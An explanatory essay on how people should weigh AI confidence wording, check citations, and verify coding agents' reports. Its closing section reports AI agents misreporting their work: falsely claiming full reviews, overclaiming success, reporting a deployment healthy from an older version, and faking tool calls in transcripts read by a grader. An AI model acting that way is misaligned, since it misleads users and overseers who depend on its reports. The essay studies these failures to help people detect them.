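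The researchers estimated how often a reader would rely on a wrong answer from GPT-4o when the wording was strong. They multiplied the share of strongly worded replies that people relied on by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to MMLU questions that were wrong.

| Language | Readers relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer |
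|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

For the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its confidence phrases were weak. This didn't protect readers, because the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Translating an interface and its warnings word for word would therefore not make users equally cautious in both languages.

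The multiplication assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. This was necessarily true in the experiment because nobody saw the answers, but in ordinary use people can reject an answer that looks implausible. The models also used confidence phrases only because the researchers prompted them to. By default, models seldom express confidence, and earlier research found that people rely on answers without confidence phrases even more than on strongly worded ones.

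### Trust over a series of answers

People who use a model every day can learn from its mistakes. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For each answer, participants predicted whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their prediction, and then learned the result.

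The AI was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. After the first ten questions, one group saw five wrong answers with a confidence of 70% to 100%. This group bet about 5 cents on average, and 78% of its predictions were right. A group that saw no such errors bet 7 cents, and 89% of its predictions were right. Five right answers with low confidence did less harm. The group that saw them gained 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for the group that saw confident errors and 5.2 for the group that saw neither.

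People's willingness to bet recovered more slowly than the accuracy of their predictions. In the last 20 rounds, people who had seen the five confident errors predicted correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% in the group that had seen none, but they bet only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8. This caution reduced their winnings, since someone who is right 90% of the time at even stakes would gain 8 cents per round by always betting the full 10. When the confident errors occurred only in mathematics or only in trivia, people bet less on both, though the drop was larger in the subject where the errors occurred.

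The AI's confidence in this game was a much better signal than a real model's. With those ranges, it would have an AUROC of about 0.96, excluding the five misleading answers. Participants also learned within seconds whether the AI was right.

People need feedback to learn which model to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to adopt a consistently right model's answers 67% of the time and a consistently wrong model's 21% of the time. Without feedback, they adopted the right model's answers 38% of the time and the wrong model's 48%. The betting game shows how people react to errors they discover, but someone who asks a chatbot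 about a medicine or a distant war may never discover its errors.

### Whether money makes people more careful

The betting game also paid people for being right, which few of the other studies did. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the effect of payment in experiments with 3,132 people in total. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and the model used was almost always wrong about them. Participants could always decline to answer.

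In one experiment without payment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could consult one. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100 and cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10%. When participants with AI access gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, they asked for advice slightly less often and got 17% right. People with the same incentive but no AI got 33% right.

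A financial incentive therefore makes people somewhat more careful, but it doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong. Ten cents is a small incentive, and a lawyer with a career at stake may behave differently.

People's confidence in their own answers probably explains more of the variation between studies. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers sometimes differed from the AI's. When they differed, participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had been least sure of their own, and 36% of the time if they had been most sure. Experiments with obscure questions will therefore tend to find more reliance than experiments on subjects people know well.

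### Reported trust and appropriate reliance

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system. Self-reported trust is a poor measure of *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Someone can report high trust and still check everything, or report low trust and follow the advice anyway.

Jones and colleagues found that students often followed an adviser they rated as unreliable. In their first experiment, students talked to an adviser that was wrong four times in a row, and learned of each error. They later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, well below the other advisers, yet 61% of them had adopted its answer to the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about. By contrast, Villavicencio and colleagues found that participants who saw relation-level marks opened far fewer links, but their questionnaire answers about trust did not differ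 significantly from those of the other groups.

Questionnaires can still show what people think a confidence label means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. High confidence raised perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Trust ratings fell further when people learned that a confident answer was wrong than when they learned that a hesitant one was wrong. In separate interviews with eight people, some took confidence to mean the probability that the answer was right, and others thought it meant the share of the answer that came from a source. One thought that a very confident system had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

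That last reading is the most dangerous, because people mistake a guess about accuracy for a report of a check that nobody made. The small effect on ratings is consistent with the large effects in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment. Warren and colleagues' participants had nothing to decide, while Fregosi and colleagues' participants, when stuck on a puzzle, had to choose between their own answer and the AI's.

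### More accurate models

The models in these experiments were wrong far more often than the leading models of 2026 are on everyday questions. People probably react to confident wording from newer models in the same way, because two of the experiments used simulated systems, so their results did not depend on any model's abilities. But those reactions have different consequences when most answers are right.

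In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, participants who saw no uncertainty marks accepted about 82% of the AI's right answers and about half of its wrong ones. Each question had two possible answers, so rejecting one meant choosing the other. If the AI gave 50 right and 50 wrong answers, these participants would get 41 right by accepting its right answers and 25 by rejecting its wrong ones. The total of 66 is close to the 65.7% that the study measured. They would have got only 50 right by always agreeing with the AI.

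If the AI were right 95% of the time and people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates, they would score about 80 out of 100 (78 from accepting right answers and 2.5 from rejecting wrong ones), compared with 95 if they always agreed. Second-guessing at these rates helps only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. People would presumably agree more often with a model they knew was this accurate, so the real loss would be smaller. Even so, advice from laboratory studies to be more sceptical may not suit an accurate model. Users should overrule such a model when a check fails, but rarely because an answer sounds hesitant.

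Rare errors are also harder to learn from. A participant in the betting game could see five confident errors in five rounds. A user of a model that is wrong 2% of the time would encounter five errors of any kind in about 250 answers, and would have to notice them. Trust would probably fall more slowly than in the game, and overreliance could go unnoticed for longer.

The older results still apply fairly directly to very hard questions, which even the most accurate models of late 2026 often get wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5. The models often got most of the details right, but all of them failed the hardest question.

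### Using confidence without being misled by it

The experiments suggest that users should decide how sure they need to be before they see how confidently the model's answer is worded. In the £20 example, skipping the check made sense only if the answer had at least a 97.8% chance of being right. In Rathi and colleagues' English test, 11.3% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. At that error rate, the £20 check would prevent an average loss of about £100, so it would be worth doing even when the answer was strongly worded. Users should also ignore the length of an explanation, because longer explanations raised readers' confidence without improving their judgement.

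After a confident error, an updated count of a model's right and wrong answers is a better guide than the memory of being misled. Suppose a model has been right 95 times out of 100 and then makes five confident errors in a row. Its record is now 95 out of 105, or about 90%, which may well justify more checking. If the next 45 answers are right, its record rises to about 93%. Separate counts for each kind of question would stop errors in mathematics from affecting trust in its answers about trivia. Keeping these counts requires finding out which answers were right, which is another reason to keep checking a random few of the accepted ones.

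Designers should first test whether the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on their users' questions, because it may not. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports experiments in which stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right. If the confidence passes the test, any confidence label should state what it means, for example "about 9 in 10 answers with this label were right; nobody has checked this one". Designers also need to test the wording separately in each language.

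Whether a system should err on the side of low confidence depends on what users do next. Warren and colleagues favour cautious labels because confident errors reduce trust more, and the betting game supports this view. But Fregosi and colleagues' participants, who could rely only on their own reasoning, mostly rejected right advice that sounded hesitant. A cautious label is therefore safest when users can easily check the answer, because doubt then leads them to look it up instead of discarding it.

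Designers should test a label by comparing people who see it with people who don't, recording how many right answers each group accepts, how many wrong ones it rejects, and how many of its final decisions are right. The test should include a realistic share of wrong answers. Counting how many people open a checking tool is not enough. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used such a tool at least once, yet overreliance persisted, and some people checked an answer by asking the same chatbot that had given it.

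## Checking sources and quotations

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real, and it answered that they were. That answer was only testimony about evidence, and it came from the source whose reliability was in doubt. A search of a legal database would have shown him that the cases did not exist.

A citation gives a reader better grounds than a bare answer only if someone follows it up. That takes five checks, which run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

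1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain the quoted words?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Is it reliable on this point?
5. What did the answer leave out?

### One answer, five checks

Suppose someone asks a model whether standing desks help with back pain. The model answers that they cut it by a third, cites a 2023 trial by Hartley, and quotes the words "participants with standing desks reported 32% less back pain". (The trial and everything else in this example are invented.)

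*Does the source exist?* The reader looks up the title on the journal's site and confirms the author and year. Hartley's trial is in the journal. Searching the journal's site is safer than relying on the model's link, which may lead to a different paper. A dead link doesn't prove the model made the source up, because real pages move and disappear. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, often has a copy.

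*Does it contain the quoted words?* The reader opens the full paper and searches for five or six consecutive words from the quotation. They are there, exactly as the model gave them. (If the answer had only paraphrased Hartley, there would be no wording to search for, and the reader would have to go straight to the next check.)

*Does it support the claim?* The full sentence in the paper reads: "After two weeks, participants with standing desks reported 32% less back pain, but by six months the difference had disappeared." The source is real and the quotation is accurate, but they don't support the claim that standing desks "cut back pain by a third", which someone deciding whether to buy a desk will take to mean lasting relief. It helps to write the claim down before opening the source, then check whether the two match on who was affected, how much, for how long and with what certainty.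 Here, the source supports only the claim that standing desks reduced reported back pain at two weeks in one trial.

*Is the source reliable on this point?* The reader now depends on Hartley instead of the model. The trial had 38 volunteers, who knew which desk they had and rated their own pain, and a desk manufacturer paid for it. The result could still be right, but the trial is weak support for it. The same paper would be a good source for the height of the desks. The reader should also find out whether a source reports original work or repeats someone else, as Carol and Bob repeated what Eve had told them.

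To check what the answer left out, the reader searches for other trials and finds one with 900 office workers that showed no difference in back pain at two weeks or six months. The reader could not have learned this from Hartley's paper, because the larger trial came later. The best answer to the original question is "probably not".

### How often citations fail

Auditors have measured dead links most thoroughly because a program can test them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten AI systems that had answered research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links were dead, and 3% to 13% were both dead and missing from the Wayback Machine. They count this second group as hallucinated, but the archive has gaps, so some of those pages may once have existed.

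The ten systems included two research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them were apparently invented. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question, and 3.5% were apparently invented. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had once led to real pages.

Medicine was one of the worst subjects for dead links. In a separate test on questions from 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on health and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% of its links on mathematics. The medical figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 7.1% and 5.3%. These figures measure only whether a patient could open the page, and the advice could still misstate what it says.

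False quotations are harder to count. Rao and colleagues mention quoted text that does not appear on the cited page but leave it for a separate study.

The largest failures come at the third check. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program extracted each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are the results for six of the models:

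| Model | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

Someone who clicked every link in GPT-5.4's reports would have found almost nothing wrong, although the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims. In the £20 example, *s* would be close to zero if the check were clicking links and the error were a claim that the cited page doesn't support.

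The audit probably overstates the problem somewhat. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may have supported only the last one. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. And a claim that the cited page doesn't support may still be true. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) reports that about 25% of citations in prestigious science journals misrepresent their source. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 23%, so it may be no worse than a published scientist, although the two figures come from different methods.

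All of these models are now several versions old, but newer versions in the audit were not consistently better. Claude Sonnet improved from 51.8% to 58.7% between versions 4.5 and 4.6, while Claude Opus and GPT-5 got worse. The models of late 2026 may therefore still have this problem.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls a model could make. The cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims when it could make two calls and 17% when it could make 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. The researchers suspect that a model with many pages to combine mixes up which fact came from which page.

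An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), suggests that long research need not have this effect. It tested public AI search engines and research agents in August 2025. The cited source supported the statement for 79% of citations from GPT-5's research agent, but only 31% from its ordinary web search. Citation accuracy seems to depend on how a system keeps track of its sources. Until a developer publishes figures for a particular product, users have no reason to trust a citation more because it comes from a report with 200 of them.

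No audit gives a comparable rate for unreliable sources, but one finding by Rao and colleagues indicates how much products differ. GPT-5.1 took 18% of its citations from the discussion site Reddit, while the other two models in that test took less than 1%. A Reddit thread can be good evidence of what annoys people about a brand of dishwasher, but it is poor evidence of a safe drug dose.

### Why unread citations persuade

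Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had people ask a commercial chatbot questions and showed them its answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

A scholar who cites a paper gives critics a way to catch mistakes, and one who invents a paper risks their career. Readers therefore have some reason to trust a human author's citations without checking them. They don't have that reason to trust a model's citations, which look the same on the page, because a model has no career to risk.

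A long source list can make an answer look more thorough without adding support. In the DeepTRACE audit, You.com's research agent listed 57 sources per answer on average and never cited 66% of them in the text.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants who checked the citations reported lower trust. They may have lost trust because of what they found, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious. The result doesn't show which, because participants chose whether to check.

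Little good data exists on how often people open sources. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park report a pilot study of only six participants, who answered obscure quiz questions with a chatbot's help. They opened the source 30% of the time when the answer was worded plainly and 70% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure". They accepted the answer 58% of the time after opening a source that matched it and 16% of the time after opening an unrelated one.

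The effect of opening a source is plausible, but the study's averages are hard to reconcile. They imply that when participants had not opened the source, they accepted nearly every answer if the source was unrelated but only about 62% if it matched, even though they should not have been able to tell the difference without opening it. In Villavicencio and colleagues' larger experiment, people who saw no uncertainty marks opened links for 56% of difficult medical questions. Participants in a laboratory have time set aside for the task and know that researchers are recording them, so people probably open sources less often in everyday use than in either study.

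### Fabricated citations in court

Courts keep unusually good records of citation failures because opponents have a motive to look up every case and judges have to rule on the result. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, kept by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in October. Two disputes from 2026 show where the checking broke down.

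The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) brings most criminal cases in England and Wales. In April, one of its senior prosecutors decided to continue prosecuting a child, and her written record of the decision cited a 2024 appeal judgment called *R v J* three times. Her superior, the Chief Crown Prosecutor, reviewed and confirmed the decision six days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the CPS disclosed the record in October, and the child's lawyers then discovered that the judgment did not exist. The error had gone undetected for more than five months, though looking up the case number would have exposed it.

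The prosecutor explained that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The child's lawyers replied that the principles she had drawn from *R v J* were not in that case either. If they were right, the replacement citation was to a real case that did not support her claims. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes the judges as calling her explanation "unsatisfactory". They nevertheless ruled that the error did not affect the outcome. A false citation leaves a claim unsupported but does not make it false, and what mattered here was whether the principles were correct in law. The judges had examined the disputed ones themselves and rejected the criticisms.

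The judgment does not explain how *R v J* got into the record. Bot Mutiny repeats the Guardian's understanding that *R v J* came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the lawyers did not read the cases properly even after a warning. Their opponents pointed out in January that a brief contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the lawyer who had signed the brief admitted that someone had used an AI tool to revise it and that he had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected version, but Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that he had "merely deleted quotation marks" and kept the invented law.

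One surviving passage cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a personal financial stake in line with its interests. The lawyer had written to the court that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain the principle it was cited for, so it did not support his argument.

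Deleting the quotation marks made the error harder to find. A word search exposes a false quotation in seconds, but someone has to read and understand the decision to catch a false paraphrase. Anyone who corrects a fabricated quotation should therefore rewrite the passage from the source, which may mean dropping the argument.

The court ruled on penalties in November. It fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. The lawyer had chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. Will had written in July that a lawyer cannot fulfil the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

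The same court had seen both kinds of error a year earlier. In *An v. Archblock* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025), a party attributed a quotation to a real decision, but the judge could not find it there or in any other case, in Delaware or elsewhere. In an argument about the disclosure of documents, the party also cited a real decision that did not involve disclosure.

In the CPS and Delaware cases, several people handled the document, and each may have assumed that someone else had opened the sources. A simple log would prevent this by recording, for every citation, the claim, the supporting passage and the name of the person who read it. The person who signs the document can then reread a few passages at random, and an empty row shows that nobody has checked that citation.

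### True quotations that mislead

A model can pass the first four checks on every citation and still give a misleading answer by choosing which sources to cite. Suppose 40 teams test a useless treatment, and each trial has a 5% chance of a favourable result through luck. Three trials picked at random would all be favourable about once in 8,000 times. But the chance that at least three of the 40 are favourable is about one in three, and an answer could then quote those three accurately. Readers also need to know how many trials there were and how these three were chosen, which the quotations don't show.

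Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested for one-sided answers with 168 questions on contested public issues. Many of the questions favored one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. Research agents gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of these questions, depending on the product. When the researchers reversed a question, GPT-5's research agent could give a one-sided answer in the opposite direction. Two users with opposite opinions could therefore each get a well-sourced report that confirmed their view.

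The measure is crude. A question that begins with "why" asks for reasons on one side, and a helpful person might also give only those. An answer with ten points for and one weak point against would count as balanced. But users who ask leading questions most need to hear the other side, so the finding matters regardless of the exact percentages.

A user can reduce this risk in three steps.

1. Ask the question neutrally ("How far can alternative energy replace fossil fuels?"), or ask it both ways in separate chats.
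2. Ask for the strongest source against the answer, and put that source through the same checks. "Strongest" matters, because a model asked only for objections may supply weak ones that are easy to dismiss.
3. Search independently, using words that someone on the other side would use. In medicine, look for a systematic review, whose authors set rules for which studies to include before they collect them. In law, look for later decisions that disagree with the cited one.

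The user needs to search independently because the model also selected the contrary source it gave. If the model replies that there is no serious evidence against its answer, the user has only its testimony about everything it did not show. A list of the searches it ran would be better, since the user could repeat them and try others.

One contrary source does not make the evidence evenly divided. In the standing-desk example, the contrary trial deserved more weight because it was much larger. A single contrary study against 30 good ones would change the answer very little.

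### What automated checkers catch

Programs can do some of this work, and they are most dependable on checks that need the least judgement. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a link checker that requests each page and looks for dead ones in the Wayback Machine. It reports whether each page is live, dead but once real, probably invented, or impossible to classify. When three models used it to correct their own citations, the share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

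The true figures are a little higher, because some sites block automated visitors. The tool could not classify about 20% of Claude's links. When the researchers opened a sample of unclassified links in a real browser, about 11% were dead, which would bring Claude's total to roughly 3%. The tool helps only models that act on its reports. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

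Other checkers look up a reference's title, authors and date in a database of publications. They catch invented papers and wrong details, but they pass any real paper, however irrelevant. *BizSage* (2026), which presents a research agent for business studies, includes an audit of rival systems. One rival, InternAgent-1.5, produced only five invented references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. The audit comes from a competitor, but any checker that tests only whether a source exists would miss irrelevant references like these.

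A program can also check quotations mechanically if it has the full text. It can search for the quoted words and report the nearest match, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation. Anyone can repeat the search and get the same result.

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires a program that can interpret text. Haan's SemanticCite first removes the attribution from the claim, such as the team's name and the year, leaving only the finding. It then divides the source into short overlapping chunks, finds those closest to the claim in wording and meaning, and passes the best ones to a language model. The model classifies the claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain, and the system returns the passages with an explanation.

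The "partially supported" class covers a common error, which is exaggerating what a source says. Haan's example is a claim that exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in heart disease risk, citing a source that reports reductions of "up to 50% in some studies". A yes-or-no checker would have to pass the exaggeration or reject a claim that has some basis. Reading the full text also helps, since many checkers use only the abstract, which often omits a study's limits. But because the system removes attributions, it may pass a claim that the source only repeats from someone else. It also reads only the cited source, so it cannot detect what the answer left out.

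A second model's verdict on whether a source supports a claim is also testimony. If the model answers from memory, without the source, its verdict is worth little more than ChatGPT's assurance in *Mata*. The verdict of a model that has read the source is worth more or less depending on how often the model has been right about similar claims. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared their AI judge with human annotators on 100 such decisions and found a correlation of 0.62, which they describe as moderate agreement. A judge with that level of agreement can help to compare products over thousands of citations, where some of its errors cancel out, but it is a weak basis for relying on any single citation.

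Suppose a source supports half of the claims in a report, and a checker correctly judges 80% of the supported claims and 80% of the unsupported ones. Out of 100 claims, it passes 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, so a claim that passes has an 80% chance of being supported, up from 50%. Running the same checker again would probably repeat its mistakes, so a second check with a different model may help more.

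The passages a checker returns are more useful than its verdict, because the reader can test them without trusting either model. Reading three sentences takes far less time than finding them in a 20-page paper, and an interface can display them beside the claim. If the checker reports that a claim has no support, the reader still has to search the source, since the checker may have retrieved the wrong passages. Even when a passage supports the claim, the reader should read the sentences on either side of it, where Hartley's six-month result would have been.

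## Checking code and reports of finished work

People also ask AI models to carry out tasks, and must judge whether the work is done. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands, sometimes for hours, and then writes a summary. Suppose a small hotel's booking site charges some guests twice, and the owner asks an agent to fix it. The agent reports, "Fixed. All 140 tests pass." A *test* is a short program that runs part of another program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. One test might book a £120 room and check that the guest pays £120.

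An agent's report of finished work is testimony, which the code's owner might accept because the agent has been right before. The checkable evidence is the code change (a line-by-line record of what the agent added and removed), the tests, the log of commands and their output, and a fresh run of the tests on a clean copy of the code.

### Checking the artifacts in order

The order matters because a fresh run proves little if it uses the wrong version or weakened tests.

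1. Find the change. Programmers save each version under a unique identifier and often keep several parallel lines of versions, called branches. Confirm that the change is on the branch the site will use.
2. List the files that changed and see whether the agent altered any tests. An altered test may demand less than the original. Some alterations are legitimate, because a fix can change what the program is supposed to do, but the agent should not be the only judge of that. Run the old tests on the new code and find a reason for every failure.
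3. Match the log to the run. It should show the version's identifier, the command, the time and the full output.
4. Run the original tests on a clean copy, on a machine the agent has not used. Leftover files or settings on the agent's machine can make broken code pass.
5. Repeat the original complaint. Make the kind of booking that charged guests twice, first on the old version, to confirm that it goes wrong there, and then on the new one.

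*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted the mistake. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done", but had sent the work to a different branch from the one under review. Checking the branch under review would have revealed the mistake. Another agent reported that a site was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result belonged to an older version and the new one had not started. A third said it had repaired a database by adding set-up instructions, but the routine meant to run them discarded every one. The user found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors. The tests, uploads and edits were real, but they didn't establish what the reports claimed.

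A log is independent of the agent only if the agent could not write to it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites an incident in which agents expected a grader to read their transcripts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A separate program should therefore record what the agent does. A clean rerun also helps because it doesn't depend on the agent's log.

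### How often reports overstate the work

Yang and colleagues also drew a random sample of 435 reports from real programming sessions and compared each with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Among 339 claims that users had challenged, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Some errors were minor, such as a wrong count of files, so the 37% does not measure how many reports would have led someone to accept broken work.

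Smyth and colleagues measured a narrower kind of false report. They gave 12 models long but feasible review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and recorded which files each agent opened. An agent counted as having opened a file if it saw a single distinctive line of it. The table shows how the runs ended for five of the models and for all 12 combined.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
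|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a misleading report. Among the runs where the agent did not admit a gap in its review, only 37% had every file opened. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

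These rates are probably much higher than in everyday work. The researchers designed the tasks to require thoroughness, partly because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and developers have since released newer models. But the results are a good reason to check the log when an agent claims to have read everything, which is easy to do.

The laboratories report the same problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 5 system cards (documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks) include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in coding work. Anthropic adds that when Opus 5 delegates part of a task to subagents, it can pass on their claims without verifying them. The user then gets second-hand testimony that looks like a first-hand report.

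Agents also often report success when the whole task has failed. In *AppWorld*, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, a program can inspect the database afterwards to see whether the agent did what the user asked. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that explicitly signal completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. AI judges often accepted these claims because the closing messages sounded confident.

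An AI judge does better when it has to compare each claim with the record. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks what the agent observed, which version the observation concerned, how much of the task it covered, and whether the evidence establishes the stated cause. The detector caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 60%. Like SemanticCite, the detector returns the excerpts behind each verdict so a person can check them.

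### When a passing test is evidence

Passing a test is evidence of correct code only if the test would probably have failed had the code been wrong. The test with the £120 room meets this condition if it fails on the old version of the booking site, which charges the guest £240. A test that checks only that the payment page opens would pass on both versions, so it provides no evidence about double charging.

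Mark Seemann, a programmer who writes about software design, argued in January 2026 that tests a model writes after the code are mostly ceremony. He favours test-driven development, in which the programmer writes a test before the feature exists, runs it and watches it fail. Like an experimental result, that failure supports the hypothesis that the test can detect the missing feature. When a model writes tests for finished code, they usually pass from the start, but they would also pass if they checked nothing. Reading the tests may catch obvious mistakes, but Seemann points out that careful reviewers miss errors in ordinary code too.

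*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) provides evidence for his worry. The researchers planted faults in 145 past changes to three widely used programming libraries, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would have protected the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. Test-writing tools normally keep only tests that pass on the current code, so they would have discarded the tests that exposed faults. Most of the tests that protected a fault still did so at the end of the project history the researchers followed.

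The best reply to Seemann is that a programmer can still check that a test fails on wrong code after writing the right code. For a bug fix, running the new test on the old version takes seconds. For a new feature, someone can break the code on purpose, run the test and then restore the code. Seemann recommends this himself, so the remaining disagreement is over whether a person has to be involved. A program can break the code and save each failure for anyone to inspect. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) goes further by having one AI agent write tests while another plants faults, and reports that this finds more real defects than earlier methods.

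This reply seems right about whether a test can detect anything, but a test also has to fail for the right reason. Suppose the model wrote its test from the hotel's faulty code and concluded that a £120 room should cost £240. That test would fail if someone planted a fault that charged £360, but it would also fail if someone corrected the price to £120. Someone therefore has to compare the expected values with a source other than the code, such as the hotel's price list. Models can do part of this. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) notes that they can sometimes infer what a program is meant to do from more than its code. But the owner can read "£120" in a test without knowing how to program, and checking that figure is probably the most useful thing a person can do with a minute to spend on the test.

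### Measuring a set of tests by planting faults

Programmers use the term *mutation testing* for fault planting. A program makes one small change to working code, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and runs all the tests. If any test fails, the tests have caught the fault. The program then restores the code and plants the next fault.

If the hotel's tests catch 12 of 20 planted faults, they catch about 60% of errors like those. If the agent's fixes are right 80% of the time, then out of 100 fixes, the 80 right ones pass, and so do 8 of the 20 wrong ones. A fix that passes is therefore right 80 times out of 88, or about 91%. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a wrong fix would do and how much effort another check would take. To reach 98%, the tests would have to catch about 92% of errors. The 60% is also a rough estimate, because it is based on only 20 faults. The true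 share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would put the chance that a passing fix is right between 87% and 95%.

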